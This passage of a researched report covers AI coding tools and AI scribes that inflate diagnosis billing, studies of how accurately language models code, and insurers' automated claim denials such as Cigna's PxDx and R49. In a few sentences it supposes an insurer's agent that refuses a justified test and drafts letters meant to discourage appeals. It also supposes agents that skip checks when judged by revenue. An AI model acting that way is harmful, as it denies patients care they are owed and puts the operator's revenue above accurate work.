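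At 39%, both automatic responses are bad. Deleting the codes would erase the diagnosis of 85 people who have the disease and are getting no help with it. Prescribing blood thinners would expose 135 people who don't have it to a risk of bleeding. A heart tracing is painless and cheap, and a 39% chance of disease is more than enough to justify one. A single normal tracing doesn't rule out atrial fibrillation, which can come and go, so some members would need to wear a monitor for longer. First, though, someone could ask the woman whether a doctor ever told her she had an irregular heartbeat, and look up which chart the reviewer had been reading.

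An agent that skips these checks can also make a false code look true. If it books a cardiology visit "for atrial fibrillation", the clinic may copy those words onto its bill as the reason for the visit. Outpatient coders aren't allowed to record a suspected diagnosis, but they couldn't tell from the referral that this one was in doubt. The code would then be linked to a face-to-face visit and would count under the 2027 rule. It would also no longer show up in a search for diagnoses that led to no care.

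The insurer's incentives make this error more likely than the opposite one. The insurer keeps about $4,060 a year if nobody checks the diagnosis, but it should withdraw the code and lose that money if the check shows that the woman's heart is normal. An insurer that judges its agent by revenue, or by the number of gaps it closes, does not reward the agent for checking.

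## AI tools that write the codes

Hospitals, like insurers, can earn more from a longer list of diagnoses. Payment for a stay rises when the bill includes certain additional conditions, and many hospitals now use AI to find and record them.

### From a conversation to a claim

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by the health data company Trilliant Health, reports that some versions also suggest billing codes. Doctors have good reasons to want these tools. The study cites research on 263 clinicians at six health systems, whose burnout rate fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days of using a scribe.

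Other software searches notes, laboratory results and problem lists for diagnoses that the hospital could add to the bill. Vendors also sell "autonomous coding", in which software assigns the codes without a human coder. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit hospital respondents, in which 60% were testing or fully using ambient scribes and 45% were testing or fully using autonomous coding. One scribe vendor claims its product brings in an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, and a coding vendor advertises a five-to-one return from the first day.

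A scribe can alter a diagnosis before any coding rule applies. Suppose the seventy-year-old woman with the cough sees her own doctor, who tells her that it could be pneumonia or her heart. The outpatient rule forbids a pneumonia code as long as the draft note keeps the words "could be". But if the scribe shortens the sentence to "pneumonia", the rule no longer applies, and even a perfect coder will record a disease that nobody diagnosed. Only the doctor can catch the change, by reading the draft before signing it.

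A tool that searches charts cannot code anemia from an inpatient's low blood count alone. The doctor has to write the diagnosis, and the tool usually prompts them to do so, a practice the Inspector General warned Medicare Advantage insurers about. Once the doctor agrees, the code is valid under the guidelines.

### The Blue Cross analysis

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents 31 US insurers covering more than 100 million people, published an analysis of bills for hospital stays on September 24, 2026. According to the Reuters report on it, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026), more complex billing cost the insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the main reason for the stay, accounted for $653 million of the increase, or about 70%.

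Many types of stay have a higher payment tier for patients with complications or other serious conditions, and one added diagnosis code can move a stay into that tier. The share of stays billed as complex rose from 37% to 40%, according to The News International's *AI tools for health generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (2026).

Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Hospitals also recorded more anemia in these patients but did not give them more blood transfusions, a common treatment for it. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports the association's argument that such diagnoses suit AI tools because a single lab result can be enough to suggest them.

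The September analysis built on the association's earlier research. Wennberg and colleagues had set out a method for this kind of estimate in March. They took commercial insurance claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 and kept only the types of stay that have more than one payment tier. They calculated what the later stays would have cost if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level, and counted the difference from the actual cost as the cost of more intense coding.

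Suppose an ordinary stay costs $10,000, a complex one costs $15,000, and the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 37% to 40%. Thirty more stays are billed at the higher price, so the method's estimate of the extra cost is 30 × $5,000, or $150,000. The calculation applies the same prices to both shares, so a general rise in prices cannot inflate the estimate. However, the method has no separate measure of how sick the patients were, so a real rise in illness can inflate it.

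### Anemia after childbirth

Wennberg and colleagues therefore looked for a condition with a treatment that shows up on claims. They chose anemia from blood loss after childbirth and compared how often hospitals coded it with how often they gave transfusions.

| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where anemia coding grew by 30% or more | | |
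| Anemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | | |
| Anemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals with fast growth tripled their anemia codes while transfusions rose by 0.4 percentage points. But they had started at half the rate of the other hospitals, so part of the increase may be catching up. The other hospitals recorded about seven and a half anemia codes per transfusion in early 2025. At that ratio, a transfusion rate of 1.2% would correspond to an anemia coding rate of about 9%, so catching up could explain roughly five of the 8.3 points. This is only a rough estimate because the percentages are small and rounded.

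A change in who reads the charts could also produce a jump. Hospitals employ documentation specialists to look for missing diagnoses, but RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that not all documentation departments review maternity cases. Those that do often record this anemia, especially after a cesarean section. A hospital that extended its reviews to the maternity ward would see a sudden rise with or without AI.

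The best evidence of false codes comes from a Blue Cross insurer's audit of a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. The share of the system's maternity stays coded with this anemia had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. An obstetrician helped check the charts, and fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis (a PPV below 20%). If that held for all the system's maternity stays coded with this anemia in 2024, nearly one in five new mothers there had a code for an anemia she did not have by those criteria.

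The audit covered only one system. The insurer picked it because its numbers looked extreme, and the insurer would gain from finding errors. Wennberg and colleagues do not give the number of charts or the criteria. The result also does not mean that the hospital broke a coding rule, since a doctor's statement is enough to support a code.

### Fuller recording and false recording look the same

Claims data cannot show why a code has become more common. The share of patients with the code rises if more patients have the condition, if hospitals record more of the true cases, or if they record more false ones.

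Treatment data help test the first explanation, because doctors would presumably give more transfusions if more mothers were losing dangerous amounts of blood. But the data can't distinguish between the other two. Suppose two hospitals with 1,000 births a year each go from 40 anemia codes to 123. At one, 150 mothers had anemia each year and the hospital has become better at recording it, so all 123 codes can be true. At the other, only 40 mothers had anemia each year, so at least 83 of the codes are false. Transfusions don't increase at either hospital, and their claims look identical.

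Transfusion is also an imperfect marker. Doctors treat milder anemia with iron, and the coding guidelines allow a secondary diagnosis that needed only extra tests or nursing, so a mother who never received blood can have a correct anemia code. In a CNBC interview quoted in Bot Mutiny, Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, said that many of the newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate, but some raise the payment without influencing the patient's care.

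Insurers could settle much of this by reading a random sample of charts from before and after a hospital adopted the tools. But Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* that insurers seldom hold the clinical data they would need to check claims automatically. To show how little a claim proves, the researchers had ChatGPT fill in a standard Medicare claim form with invented data.

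### How much of the rise is due to AI

The case for blaming AI depends largely on timing, which is less clear than headlines suggest. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline from before hospitals used much AI. In the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, the complex share rose from 46.8% in the second quarter of 2022 to 54.2% at the end of 2023, and to 59.8% by early 2025. More than half of the increase had happened by the end of the baseline. Some hospitals may have adopted the tools early, but the researchers sorted hospitals by how fast their coding grew, not by whether they used AI.

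Hospitals also billed for more severe illness long before these tools existed. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study in *JAMA Network Open* that found more stays with major complications between 2012 and 2016, and higher payments, without a matching rise in severity. The Inspector General reported a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. AI may have sped up a practice people already did by hand, which fits Whaley's view that the tools make it easier to act on existing billing incentives.

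The association's staff have made more cautious claims than those in its press release. Luke Chalker, its senior vice president of product and data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute and that AI tools "are playing a role". Muoio (2026) reported in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, said part of the difference between similar hospitals might be correct coding, though she thought upcoding with the help of technology was more likely.

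### What hospitals and vendors answer

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the Blue Cross analysis, gives the hospitals' case. Patients are older and have more chronic disease. Simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, so the patients who remain in hospital beds are sicker on average. Coding rules have also changed, and hospitals have legal duties to code correctly. The association adds that some insurers accuse hospitals of upcoding while describing their own members as sicker when that raises the insurers' payments.

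The shift of simple cases to outpatient care is a serious objection, because it would raise the share of hospital stays that are complex even if nobody changed how they coded. Aging is a weaker objection, because it can hardly explain why some hospitals tripled their anemia codes for new mothers in less than three years.

The fact sheet also cites the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, which rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. Hospitals calculate the index from the payment groups of their stays, which depend on the codes. If a hospital adds secondary diagnoses, its index goes up whether the patients are sicker or not, so a higher index is not evidence against upcoding.

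Companies that sell the tools say their products correct years of incomplete documentation, and they blame the billing system for the added costs (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). A provider expert interviewed by HFMA (2026), the trade association for health care finance, also attributed the increase to more accurate documentation.

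That reply is plausible but incomplete. Alberta's coders left out most of the depression that nurses found in the charts, so software that read every page would find many true diagnoses to add. But a tool that looks only for missing diagnoses, like a one-way chart review, never removes a false code.

### Higher billing for office visits

Most of the money in the March estimates was for outpatient care. According to HFMA, Blue Cross's data partner attributed at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending and $663 million in inpatient spending to AI-enabled coding over three years. Outpatient bills carry procedure codes that grade each visit by how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took, and insurers pay more for higher grades.

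Trilliant studied these visit grades at six large health systems that had publicly announced AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest grades rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on the system. For returning patients it rose by 7 to 12 points.

Trilliant did not compare these systems with similar ones that had no scribes, and much of the period came before the tools were common. The rules for grading visits also changed in 2021, putting less weight on the recorded history and examination and more on decisions or time. An earlier Trilliant analysis found the same trend nationally, with the share of physician office visits billed at the second-highest grade for returning patients rising from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. The six systems' rise for returning patients is therefore close to the rise in physician offices generally.

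Trilliant concludes that the scribes probably led to fuller documentation and that fraud is unlikely, partly because it expects AI to apply coding rules with fewer errors than people do. The study has no chart review to support that expectation, and tests of language models on coding give reason to doubt it.

### How well language models code

Researchers test a coding model by giving it clinical notes and comparing its codes with those of professional coders. The usual score is F1, which combines the two measures used throughout this text:

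F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity).

A model scores 1 if it finds every code and adds no wrong ones. It scores 0.5 if half the codes it assigns are right and it finds half of the codes it should.

In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025) built a test from 207 outpatient visit notes. Two experts coded each note, and an arbiter settled their disagreements. Given a one-line instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of 12 language models, at 0.43 for exact matches.

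Many of the wrong codes were close to the right ones. When the researchers accepted codes from the same branch of the classification, up to two levels above the exact one, the score rose to 0.54. Their example is the code for hypertensive heart disease *with* heart failure, given when the right code was for the disease *without* it. The two codes differ by one digit, and the mistake hardly matters for counting cases of heart disease. But an agent that reads the wrong code will assume the patient has heart failure, and may change her drugs or book her an appointment with a specialist.

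In the same study, accuracy also depended heavily on the setup. Detailed instructions with step-by-step reasoning raised an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.40 to 0.56. The same instructions lowered the smaller Claude 3 Haiku from 0.42 to 0.27. Training Haiku on just 67 coded notes brought it to 0.57. The model a coding product uses is therefore a poor guide to how accurately the product codes.

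By 2026 researchers were testing agents that look codes up in the official manuals as a human coder does. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs on discharge summaries from one US hospital: a classifier trained on that hospital's past codes, a language model that followed a fixed sequence of steps, and a language model free to use nine search and reference tools in any order. Both language-model designs ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The figures below are F1 scores.

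| Design | Rare codes | Common codes | Injuries and their causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.26–0.44 |
| Fixed sequence of steps | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Free use of tools | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.28–0.36 |

No design was best on every type of code. The classifier was trained on few examples of rare codes and did badly on them. The fixed sequence almost completely failed on injuries, where the guidelines require a set of linked codes for the wound, what caused it and where it happened. The free agent did better on injuries, but most of the linked codes it missed had never appeared in its search results. For the patient's later care, leaving out the code for where a fall happened is a minor error compared with a false diagnosis.

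Yock and colleagues ran a billing-code agent with six models, and 36% to 56% of the codes each submitted matched the human coders'. Even at 56%, about five of the 12 codes on a hypothetical discharge would be wrong by this standard. The agent could not invent codes, because the software rejected any code that an earlier search had not returned. In 74% to 95% of the wrong answers on injuries and their causes, the agent had looked the code up in the manual and confirmed that it existed before submitting it. It had trouble judging which conditions in a summary belonged on the bill, and looking up a code's definition does not help with that.

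Some of the models' apparent errors come from the hospital codes used as the answer key. Hospital coders see the whole chart, while the models saw only the discharge summary, and some of the coders' entries are for conditions that aren't in the summary. Coders also disagree with each other. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and would probably score higher. Hospitals usually keep people in the process, and the American Hospital Association calls human validation essential. The scores are a poor guide to how often today's commercial tools make mistakes, but they show that a code can be real, specific and carefully looked up, and still not fit the patient.

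### When the next system reads the code

Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that makes AI software for health care administration, told CNBC that she opposes fully autonomous coding. She noted that diagnoses can become part of a patient's medical record, and she worries that people will trust AI-generated information too much. Software that reads the record can also rely too heavily on that information, and it can add to the record.

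Suppose a chart-searching tool finds one low blood count from after a woman gave birth and suggests "anemia" to her doctor, who accepts it and moves on. The hospital bills the code, and it goes into her history. Two years later, an AI scribe at another clinic drafts a note and fills in her past conditions from that history. A coding tool finds anemia in the note and suggests it for that visit's bill. Her record now has several entries for anemia from two organizations, all based on one blood test.

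The extra entries would be strong evidence if different doctors had made them independently. In the worked example at the start, a patient with the code has a 59% chance of having the disease. If a second doctor examined the patient independently and recorded the same code, with the same accuracy, the chance would rise to 99%. If software copied the second code from the first, the chance would still be 59%. An agent that counts entries cannot distinguish these two cases and will be almost certain that both patients have the disease.

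Several methods for finding reliable diagnoses count entries this way, including Berkowitz's ranked lists and the two-visit asthma rule for Epic's Curiosity model. They work because a wrong code is unlikely to appear twice by chance. They guard against wrong codes much less well once software carries codes from one visit to the next.

Codes written by AI can also end up in the training data for clinical alerts. An alert trained on recent claims will also learn which conditions the hospitals' coding software tends to add. If the alert then prompts doctors to look for and record those conditions, it will help produce the training data for its next version.

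*Artificial Epidemiology*, an April 2026 preprint, proposes measuring the effect of AI coding by subtracting a condition's clinical prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease) from its coded prevalence (the share who have the code). All the data in the preprint are synthetic, so it does not estimate how much harm AI coding has done.

The Alberta study's figures give this gap for real patients whose records were coded by humans. It was −1.1 percentage points for diabetes, −29.9 for hypertension and +0.3 for paralysis. A hospital could calculate the gap before and after installing a coding tool, and a rise to well above zero would be a clear warning.

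A gap near zero doesn't show that the codes are accurate, because false codes and missing codes cancel out. In the worked example the gap is only 0.38 points, although the codes are wrong for 158 of the 10,000 patients. The Alberta gap for depression was −9.7 points. A tool could close it by giving the code to 9.7% of patients, chosen at random from those without one, but about nine in ten of the new codes would be false. The hospital would also need to check the PPV of the added codes.

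Both checks require someone to find out who has the disease without relying on the codes, usually by reading charts. If an AI scribe drafted the notes and a prompt put the diagnosis in them, the chart and the code will agree because the same software produced both. Laboratory results, scans and the patient's own account are safer comparisons because the coding tools do not write them.

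## Insurers that decide coverage from codes

Hospitals and insurers add codes mostly because more codes bring higher payments. Insurers also use the codes on claims to decide whether to pay for a test or treatment, so a missing diagnosis can leave the patient with the bill. The same insurer can gain both from denying these claims and from adding codes, since risk adjustment pays it more for members with more diagnoses.

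### How a rule matches a procedure to a diagnosis

Most US health plans pay only for care that is "medically necessary". Someone has to read the patient's record to judge whether it is. Former executives told ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organizations, that processing a refusal can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. Many blood tests cost no more than that, so paying the claim was often cheaper.

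An insurer can review claims even more cheaply with a lookup table that lists, for each procedure code, the diagnosis codes the insurer accepts as a reason for the procedure. When a claim arrives, software looks for its pair of procedure and diagnosis codes in the table. If the pair is there, the insurer pays, and if not, the software marks the claim for refusal. The software doesn't use the doctor's note, because clinics don't normally send it with the claim.

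Suppose an insurer accepts a vitamin D test for osteoporosis or a known vitamin D deficiency, but not for bone pain.

| | Accepted diagnosis on the claim | No accepted diagnosis on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's condition justifies the test | The insurer pays, correctly | The insurer refuses a test it should cover |
| The patient's condition does not justify it | The insurer pays for a test it should not cover | The insurer refuses, correctly |

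Software can wrongly refuse a claim even when its codes are accurate. A doctor may write in the note that a patient with bone pain also has osteoporosis, while the office bills the test under the bone pain alone. The osteoporosis is then missing from the claim, so the software can't find it. The clinic can usually send a corrected claim if someone notices the refusal and opens the note.

The coding rules can also make a wrong refusal unavoidable. Doctors outside the hospital are not allowed to code a deficiency that is only suspected, so the claim for a first test may list only the symptom. An insurer whose table covers the test only for a known deficiency would then refuse the test that could confirm it.

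### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna calls its version PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, built it with his team after Cigna hired him in 2010 to look for savings. He told ProPublica that his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. Software compared claims with Cigna's list, turned down those that didn't match, and passed the refusals to medical directors, the doctors Cigna employs to review claims.

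Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former Cigna employees said that the company's doctors signed PxDx refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that rate.

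She also signed the refusal sent to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test in the fall of 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

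The second refusal is more worrying because van Terheyden had asked for a review and got the same kind of reasoning. A human reviewer who applies the table's logic to a patient's file can repeat the table's error.

### Why few errors come back

Cigna's decision about a nerve test shows how a procedure got onto the list. In 2014 the company was paying for every such test, which can detect nerve damage from diabetes and other diseases. An internal presentation described this as "Pay for all conditions without review." Cigna's staff estimated that listing the test would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, although its staff also expected "a negative customer experience".

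In another document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Suppose a third of the 17,800 refused claims, about 5,900, had an accepted diagnosis in the doctor's note. If 5% of those patients appeal and all of them win, about 300 get their money and 5,600 do not. An insurer that measured its accuracy by lost appeals would calculate an error rate below 2%.

Nobody outside Cigna knows what share of refusals are wrong. According to ProPublica, the chair of a House committee cited figures from Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans in a letter to the company. Members appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization (the insurer's approval before a treatment), and about 80% of the appeals succeeded, so about 16% of all these refusals were overturned. The 80% can't be applied to refusals that nobody appealed, because people with strong cases are probably more likely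 to appeal. It also can't be applied to PxDx, which handles different claims.

### Cigna's defense

Cigna told the reporters that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with correct diagnosis codes. It called the claim that its doctors reject cases without examining them "incorrect", but declined to explain further. It also said that the reviews take place after patients receive care, that not all claims go through PxDx, and that any savings went to its clients.

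PxDx may well speed up some payments, but it can't have sped up payment for the nerve test, because Cigna was already paying for that without review. The point about timing is true, but a patient who has just paid $350 for one blood test may hesitate to get another.

Muney's argument is better. He said that the system cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, including for care that was useless or even harmful, and that having doctors review each one would add to the cost of medicine. His argument assumes that patients whose claims lack an accepted code almost never have an accepted condition, which is false for many conditions. More than a third of the Alberta hospital patients without a code for high blood pressure did have high blood pressure. Doctors' claims may be more complete than those hospital codes, but Cigna would need to check that for each procedure on the list by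 reading a sample of the refused patients' notes.

### The lawsuit

Cigna members sued the insurer in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they describe their case as a challenge to the refusal of thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review". In its formal reply, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

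At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let plan members' claims against Cigna for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) go ahead. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), his reason was that Cigna's own terms called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. He dismissed the members' claims for unpaid benefits but let them try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

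Three of the six plaintiffs dropped out of the case at that point. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted that they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients have little way to find out whether PxDx denied their treatment. Van Terheyden's letter, for example, said only that his test was unnecessary.

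Another plaintiff left in August 2026. The two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna then asked the judge to extend the deadlines, in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed schedule, the two sides would finish arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected members. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court has yet to decide whether PxDx was lawful. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

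### Lowering the payment for a visit

On October 1, 2025, Cigna introduced a policy called R49, which changes the procedure code but not the diagnosis. It applies to the two highest grades of office visit and consultation. If a doctor bills these grades more often than similar doctors do, and the claim doesn't seem to support the grade, Cigna pays for the visit at one grade lower, which doctors call downcoding.

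*Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups* (Cantrell, 2025) gives two of Cigna's example diagnoses, "earache" and "sore throat". The screening also considers other diagnoses and services on the claim, according to a Cigna notice that Murphy quotes in *Cigna auto-downgrade of high E/M levels a troubling start to new*. Becker's reports in *Cigna debuts controversial downcoding policy, on hold for California HMO plans* that the policy exempts children under one, some transplant patients and claims from mental health providers.

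The doctors' main objection is that the grade depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took, and a claim can't show either. In a letter to Cigna, the American Medical Association (AMA, 2025) cited the billing rules' warning that a final diagnosis does not determine how complex a visit was. For example, when a man can barely swallow, his doctor has to rule out an abscess that threatens his breathing. If he turns out to have an ordinary infection, the claim will carry the same diagnosis as a two-minute visit for a sore throat.

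The AMA also objected to the procedure for disputing a cut, which requires the doctor to fax the record to Cigna. It proposed that Cigna request records only from the few doctors whose billing stands out, and cut a payment only after someone has read the record.

Insurers defend the practice as narrow. In a letter to Maryland legislators, their trade association AHIP (2026) said the practice affects a small group of doctors who differ from their peers. Cigna expected R49 not to affect about 99% of the doctors in its network. Comparing doctors is a reasonable way to find those who overbill, but it will also flag those whose patients are sicker than average, and it can't show which of a doctor's visits were overbilled.

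A doctor can ask to leave the program after five reduced claims. Cigna then checks the records for a sample of reduced claims and lets the doctor leave if at least 80% were billed correctly. A doctor who billed 75 of 100 correctly stays in the program, and Cigna keeps reducing their payments even though its own review found that three-quarters of the reductions were wrong.

### What regulators did about R49

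Cigna's accounts of the review are hard to reconcile. In Becker's *What's new with Cigna?*, a spokesperson said that "claims will be individually reviewed for coding accuracy". According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026), Cigna confirmed to the regulator in December 2025 that it lowers codes on its internal assessment alone, and that the doctor has to appeal and send more information. Both can be true only if "reviewed" means that Cigna looked at the claim but not the patient's record.

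The regulator found that this violated state law, fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop lowering visit codes automatically. *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause* (Hille and Bazos, 2026) reports that Cigna reprocessed the affected Maryland claims back to October 2025. Cigna said it would continue limited reviews in line with the law and that the policy affects around 1% of its physicians nationally.

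The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026) then told all insurers in the state that if they have good reason to doubt a code, they can dispute the claim, ask for the record, and pay or refuse after reading it. They may not change the code first and wait for the doctor to object. Indiana has gone further. According to the AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026), a law signed there in March bars insurers from lowering a code based on the diagnosis alone or an automated tool alone. In California, the policy was on hold for one type of plan while a state regulator reviewed it.

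*Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?* (Hardy, 2026) reports that the practice is spreading elsewhere. If insurers keep the lowered code in their files, it will mislead later readers too. Software that uses past visits to estimate how much care a patient needs would find a run of simple visits for someone whose doctor recorded complicated ones.

### Codes that open coverage

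Doctors know which codes insurers accept, and some choose them for that reason. For *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients*, Wynia, Cummins and colleagues (2000) asked US physicians about three tactics for getting a patient covered: exaggerating how ill the patient was, changing the diagnosis on the bill, and reporting symptoms the patient did not have. Of the 720 who replied, 39% had used at least one of them "sometimes" or more often in the past year. Physicians who thought good care required gaming the system were much more likely to do so, and worry about prosecution for fraud made no measurable difference.

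The 39% figure covers all three tactics, so fewer doctors had changed a billing diagnosis. But doctors may have underreported these tactics, since people seldom exaggerate their own deception. The survey is also more than 25 years old, and insurers have since automated much of the checking that doctors were trying to get around, which could have made the practice more tempting or more difficult.

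An older study found the opposite substitution, with doctors leaving out a diagnosis to protect the patient. Rost, Smith and colleagues (1994) surveyed primary care physicians for *The Deliberate Misdiagnosis of Major Depression in Primary Care*. About half reported that within the previous two weeks they had used another code, such as fatigue or insomnia, for a patient they recognized as depressed. Some were unsure of the diagnosis, while others expected trouble getting paid for treating depression or feared that the patient would later struggle to get insurance.

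Such a code can help the patient at the time and harm them later. The doctor who wrote "fatigue" knows what it meant, but a new clinic has only the code. If an agent there checks for a history of depression before suggesting a drug that can worsen it, the agent will find only tiredness and poor sleep.

Weight-loss drugs now give doctors a strong reason to add a false diagnosis. Many US insurers cover Ozempic for type 2 diabetes but refuse to cover its active ingredient, semaglutide, for weight loss. A false diabetes code can therefore save a patient hundreds of dollars a month. Claims data are a poor way to measure how often this happens, because a diabetes code is consistent with an Ozempic prescription even when the code is false.

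Requiring a matching prescription, as the best rules for skin diseases do, doesn't help here, because the doctor wrote the code to get the prescription. A normal blood sugar result doesn't show that the code is false either, since a diabetic whose drug is working would have the same result. Only a test from before the first dose, or asking the patient, could settle whether the patient had diabetes. Until then, an agent that looks for diabetics without a cholesterol drug may recommend one to this patient and send yearly reminders about an eye examination for a disease the patient never had.

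Checking that the note and the claim agree does not catch a false diagnosis that the doctor wrote in both. In a tip sheet, Cigna tells doctors to make sure the two agree. Its example is a note with the code E11.9, which the sheet labels type 1 diabetes, but E11.9 is the ICD-10-CM code for type 2.

### Software in prior authorization

Unlike a table, which can only compare codes, a language model can read the notes. Software can now look for the osteoporosis in a case like van Terheyden's at a small fraction of what a medical director costs, which changes the economics that led to PxDx. Insurers are spending heavily on such tools. UnitedHealth Group expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, though that figure covers more than claims.

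A tool that uses more than billing codes can still lead to unfair decisions. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 concerns nH Predict, a UnitedHealth tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used these estimates to cut off payment for elderly patients. UnitedHealth has denied that the tool makes coverage decisions. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the suit has survived one major challenge and that UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal information. The dispute is over the use of an average, because a patient's needs may differ from those of similar patients.

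Medicare began testing its own version, the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot, in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds and certain knee operations. Doctors send medical records with their requests, so the software has more than codes to work with. Software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, so these clinicians work for companies that gain from refusals.

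An insurer's agent could also ask for missing information. If a claim listed bone pain but no accepted diagnosis, the agent could request the note, find the osteoporosis and approve the test in minutes. If instructed to close cases quickly, the same agent could refuse the test and draft a letter with reasons specific enough to discourage an appeal.

### What the human reviewer has to read

Many of the new rules require a person to take part in refusals. More than a dozen states passed laws on AI in health care in 2025, according to PYMNTS, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas are among those that bar AI from being the sole decision-maker when an insurer refuses prior authorization. PxDx shows that a person can take part with very little review. A doctor spent 1.2 seconds signing each refusal, which meant the software was never formally the sole decision-maker.

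Under CMS rules in force since 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer must consider the individual patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes when deciding coverage, and a physician or other qualified professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. California has had a similar law for many private plans since January 2025. The table shows what software may do alone under each arrangement.

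| System or rule | What software may do alone | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx, as ProPublica described it | Approve claims, and mark others for a doctor to refuse | Codes on the claim |
| Cigna's R49, where states allow it | Lower a visit by one grade | The claim and the doctor's billing pattern |
| Maryland's rule on visit codes | Pay, or dispute the code and ask for records | The record, before any cut |
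| Indiana's 2026 law | Flag a claim, but not be the sole basis for lowering it | More than the diagnosis |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | Support approval, but not refuse | Records the doctor submits |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Approve, but not refuse on medical grounds | The patient's history and notes |

Whether a law covers a system like PxDx also depends on the law's wording. Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm, and most legislators hardly have a fixed lookup table in mind when they write "artificial intelligence". Indiana's law avoids the argument by covering any automated process, program or tool. The federal Inspector General's February 2026 guidance also covers algorithms that decide on coverage, but it is not binding, as Parker Poe's *OIG Guidance Warns Physician Practices of Compliance Risks Associated With Medicare Advantage* (2026) explains.

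Letting software approve claims on its own but not refuse them is sensible, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment. But the software will still approve claims whose codes were chosen to get coverage, and the person who refuses a claim may not have looked at anything. A regulator could test for that by collecting review times like those ProPublica reported, and by having outside doctors reread a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. A reviewer who reads only a summary written by the insurer's agent would pass the timing test and might still miss the osteoporosis.

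## Clinical agents that read codes in the record

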